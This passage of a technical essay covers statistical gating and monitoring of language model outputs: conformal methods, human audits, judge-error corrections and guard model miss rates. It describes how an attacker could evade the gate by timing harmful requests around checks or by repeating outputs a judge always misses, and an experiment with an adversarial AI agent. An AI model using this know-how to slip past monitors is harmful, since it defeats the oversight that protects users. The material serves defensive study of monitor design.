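The attacker must not know in advance which outputs the operator will check. Otherwise, the attacker could send harmless requests when a check was coming and harmful ones when it wasn't, and the gate would open fully. The proof still holds if the attacker knows π and learns about past checks. Zhao and colleagues also let the probability of a check depend on the request, so an operator could check medical answers more often, provided that each harm found is counted as one divided by the probability of checking that request.

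Rare checks make the gate erratic. With η = π = 1%, one detected harm lowers the tracker by almost 1, which can switch the gate from releasing everything to refusing nearly everything. Recovery takes 10,000 requests, or five days of Swahili traffic. Reducing the step η to 0.01% would limit each drop to 0.01 but raise the allowance after a hundred days to 5 points. Checking 10% of outputs with a step of 0.1% also limits each drop to 0.01, with an allowance of 0.5 points, but requires up to 200 Swahili labels a day. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem when forecasting stock prices with labels for a tenth of the data. Their largest step produced very wide intervals, while smaller steps kept the intervals narrow and coverage near its target.

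User complaints can't replace random checks. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) points out that errors on unlabelled rounds can't be observed, and extends its guarantee to those rounds only by assuming that labels go missing completely at random. Complaints don't meet that assumption, because someone who wanted instructions for a weapon and got them is unlikely to report it.

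### Labels only for requests the system passes on

Some systems get no feedback on their own decisions. For example, a lightweight monitor might handle most requests and send a few to a person, whose verdicts are the only labels. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) designed a method for this setting in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. The method sends each request to a person with a small fixed probability and uses the verdict to work out how every candidate threshold would have done. For the other requests, it picks a threshold at random, favouring those with the best estimated record.

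Over T requests, the expected share of requests whose prediction set contains the right label falls short of the target by at most order T^(−1/3). The method passes on a share T^(−1/3) of requests, or about 2% when T is 100,000. With 100 candidate thresholds, the theorem's constants allow a shortfall of 11 percentage points over 100,000 requests, and reducing it to one point would take about 150 million requests. Skalse and colleagues prove that a cleverer choice of requests to pass on can't improve the worst case. They also assume that the whole sequence is fixed in advance, so the guarantee does not cover users who adapt.

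### Learning from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, allow an adaptive adversary. Their system, ExAUL, answers a question or declines, and receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer it gives. This is "bandit" feedback, which reveals only the outcome of the action taken. The adversary sees all earlier decisions but not the system's current random choice. ExAUL is designed to keep the share of false answers among those it gives below α.

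ExAUL handles each question in four steps.

1. It draws one of 1,000 thresholds at random, in proportion to their current weights.
2. It answers if its confidence score reaches the threshold, and otherwise declines.
3. It assigns a cost of zero to a correct answer, nearly 1 to a false one, and slightly more than α to declining.
4. It charges that cost to every threshold that would have led to the same decision, adjusted for how likely that decision was, and reduces the weights of those thresholds accordingly.

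The fourth step makes the method practical because a thumbs-down on an answer with a score of 0.7 is evidence against every threshold up to 0.7. A standard bandit algorithm would update its estimate for only one threshold at a time, and the main term of its bound would be about 30 times as large.

The proof compares ExAUL with a threshold that declines every question and so incurs a loss slightly above α each time. If ExAUL's total loss is not much higher than that threshold's, its false answers can't greatly exceed α times the number of answers. With 95% confidence, the excess is at most 4.1% of all questions over a run of 100,000 and 0.75% over a run of three million. For a separate copy that handled only Swahili, the limit over the first day's 2,000 questions would be 30%.

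In the experiments, a small language model supplied the feedback, agreeing with human annotators on about 92% of answers. In one test, an AI agent that could see the system's past decisions tried to provoke false answers. It began with only hard questions, which made ExAUL decline more often, and then mixed in ones on which the answering model was overconfident. False answers stayed below the 20% target. In simulated conversations with a 10% target, the rate of false answers had fallen to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% for a system that always answered.

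Another test mixed an easier and a harder set of questions, again with a 10% target. With GPT-5.4 as the answering model, the rate of false answers rose from 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set to 13.8% when four fifths did. Within each set, the rate hardly depended on the mix, staying at about 16% to 21% on the harder questions and 5% to 7% on the easier ones. The system therefore met its overall target only when easy questions were common enough to offset the hard ones. Lee and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the whole stream, not each dataset.

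The method is also better suited to false answers than to harmful ones, because users have a reason to mark down false answers they notice, while an attacker who gets a harmful answer would want to approve it.

### What a judged rate of 1% means

Suppose a model judge never flags a harmless output, but catches 80% of harmful outputs in English and 40% in Swahili. If the judged rate of harm is 1% in both languages, the true rates are 1.25% and 2.5%. An operator who knew these figures could bring both true rates to 1% by aiming for judged rates of 0.8% in English and 0.4% in Swahili. A 0.4% target needs at least 249 examples, but the invented assistant has only 200 in Swahili.

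Most judges also make false accusations. Let sensitivity be the share of harmful outputs that the judge labels harmful, and specificity the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmless. If r is the true harmful share of released outputs, the judged share is

j = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r),

which rearranges to

r = (j + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, for model judges.

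When harm is rare, a judge's false positives distort the measured rate of harm more than the harmful outputs it misses do. If a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and the true rate of harm is 1%, it flags 2.78% of outputs, and about 70% of those are harmless. Even if no output were harmful, it would flag 2%. In that case, a gate calibrated to keep flagged outputs to 1% of all requests would have to refuse half of the requests, if the false positives were unrelated to the gate's risk score.

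The operator should measure both error rates on outputs that the gate has released. The gate has already removed the harmful drafts that its risk score flagged, and a judge built on a similar model may well miss many of those that remain.

### How many human labels the correction needs

The judge's sensitivity and specificity must be estimated from human labels, and they can differ between groups. In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, about 200 human labels give a confidence interval ten percentage points wide. That may be enough to compare two models' accuracy, but not to check a 1% limit.

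The next table applies the standard variance formulas to the judge just described. It shows how many randomly chosen outputs people must label in one group to estimate a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, assuming the judge can provide unlimited labels.

| Method | Human labels needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,500 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 5,300 |
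| Prediction-powered inference, full weight on the judge | 3,300 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight on the judge | 1,200 |

Prediction-powered inference starts from the harm rate in the human-labelled sample. It then takes the judge's flag rate in the full traffic, subtracts its flag rate in the sample, and adds some or all of the difference to the human-labelled rate. A weight sets how much of the difference is added, and a smaller weight reduces the error a poor judge introduces.

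The correction needs more human labels than using no judge because its error depends mainly on the uncertainty in the 2% false-accusation rate, which is twice the rate of harm. At this sensitivity, the correction saves labels only if the judge wrongly flags fewer than about 0.5% of harmless outputs. However, Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it remains unbiased under shifts that bias prediction-powered inference, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference seems the better choice for an operator who can draw a fresh random sample from each group, since it makes no assumption about how the judge errs.

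Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test of whether a failure rate is below α. They convert the limit into a judged rate,

α′ = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × α,

and subtract a margin for the uncertainty in all three estimated rates. For the same judge and a 1% limit, α′ is 2.78%. With 100,000 judge labels and 1,000 human ones, of which 10 are harmful, the margin is about 0.76 points. The system passes only if its judged rate is below 2.02%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 0.03%. If the operator knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true rate of 0.89% would be low enough. Feng, Shen and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap" and found it in all the practical methods they compared. The 1,000 human labels alone could certify the 1% limit with up to four harmful outputs among them.

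The margin can also be too small. If the judge happened to catch all ten harmful examples, its estimated sensitivity would be 100% and the formula would treat that figure as certain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues avoid this in their confidence interval by adding one success and one failure to each count.

Using another group's error rates would require fewer labels but reintroduce the original problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections can become unstable when calibration sets are small, and that sharing one calibration across several models can fail. Applying English error rates to Swahili carries a similar risk. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to make a model judge's confidence better calibrated within groups, but warns that it may not protect groups absent from the calibration data.

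### Judges that an attacker can fool

Online methods take the judge's errors at face value. If the judge misses M harmful outputs and makes F false accusations over T requests, the bound for a single tracker becomes

harmful outputs ≤ αT + (1 + η)/η + M − F.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) proves a more general bound for prediction sets, which also depends on the imbalance between the two kinds of error. In the paper's image-classification test, random feedback errors made the standard method too cautious. Correct predictions far outnumbered misses, so most of the wrong reports were probably false alarms. One of its repairs ignores feedback that must be wrong, such as a reported miss when the set contained every possible label. The release gate does something similar by never sending refusals to the judge.

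An attacker can make M as large as they like by finding a harmful output that the judge always labels harmless and requesting it repeatedly. The judged rate stays at zero, and correcting for the judge's average sensitivity doesn't help because its sensitivity to that output is zero.

Random audits by people do help, and the operator can combine them with a model judge. The judge labels every released output, and a person checks each one with probability π. The tracker then uses

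estimated harm = judge's label + (person's label − judge's label)/π

for the outputs that the person checks, and the judge's label alone for the rest. On average this equals the person's label, however the judge errs, so the expected excess is still at most (1/η + 1/π)/n. Large jumps in the threshold now occur only when the person and the judge disagree. If the judge catches 80% of harmful outputs, the sudden drops that follow a found harm are only a fifth as frequent.

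### Guard models on borderline answers

Operators often use guard models as judges, and their sensitivity can be very low. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test from 17 regulatory sources in 13 language settings. Its harmful responses break a specific rule but avoid openly malicious wording, and its harmless ones respond to the same requests without breaking the rule.

| Guard model | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
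|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 3% | 13% |
| PolyGuard | 24% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 44% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45% | 45% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 49% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues built BabelGuard and trained it partly on other data from the same benchmark. BabelGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard also received the relevant rule with each response. If released outputs were like these, a judged rate of 1% would mean a true rate of about 2% with BabelGuard and about 33% with Qwen3Guard. The correction can't work for Llama Guard 3 1B, which flagged harmful and harmless responses equally often. Llama Guard 4 flagged harmless responses more often than harmful ones, so its judged rate would fall as the true rate rose. These responses are deliberately difficult, and guards should do better on ordinary traffic.

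Zhao and colleagues report results by language only for BabelGuard. Its F1 score on responses, which is lowered by both missed harm and false alarms, ranges from 0.62 in German to 0.68 in French and Spanish. Because BabelGuard raised almost no false alarms, these scores imply it caught roughly 45% to 52% of harmful responses. The differences between languages are small, but the 13 settings cover only widely spoken languages and do not include Swahili.

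The labels are uncertain. They came from five language models, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the cases on which at least four agreed. Individual human annotators agreed with these labels on 72.6% of responses, with rates from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese. With 20 responses per language, the differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

### Groups that disagree about harm

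The corrections assume that each output has one right label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues explicitly treat human judgement as the truth and assume that people agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements. But people can disagree about what counts as harmful without anyone making a mistake.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed judgements by 16,221 people in the United States on 102,463 social media comments. They compared people who had rated the same comments, adjusting for age, education and politics. The predicted probability of wanting a comment removed was 33% for women and 30% for men. It was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. Differences in how toxic people found the comments did not fully explain these gaps. For instance, women did not rate the comments as more toxic than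 men did.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams of 20, with one randomly chosen member deciding on each comment. They measured how much the removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A team that matched the national population still left Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users with the least protection. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users did as well as other users only when their group made up more than about 40% of the team. The simulation covers comments, not language model outputs, and it isolates the effect of who judges from everything else a platform does.

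A release gate can therefore meet a 1% limit in every group of users by the judges' standard but not by the users' own. The operator could ask several panels of judges to label the calibration sample, compute a threshold from each panel's labels, and apply the strictest. By the same argument as for overlapping groups, the limit then holds by every panel's standard, but the operator needs more labels and the gate refuses more requests. If one panel considers 3% of drafts harmful and another considers 4% harmful, the gate must hold back at least 2% of drafts to meet a 1% limit for the first panel and at least 3% for the second. If the panels object to entirely different drafts, it must hold back at least 5% to satisfy both.
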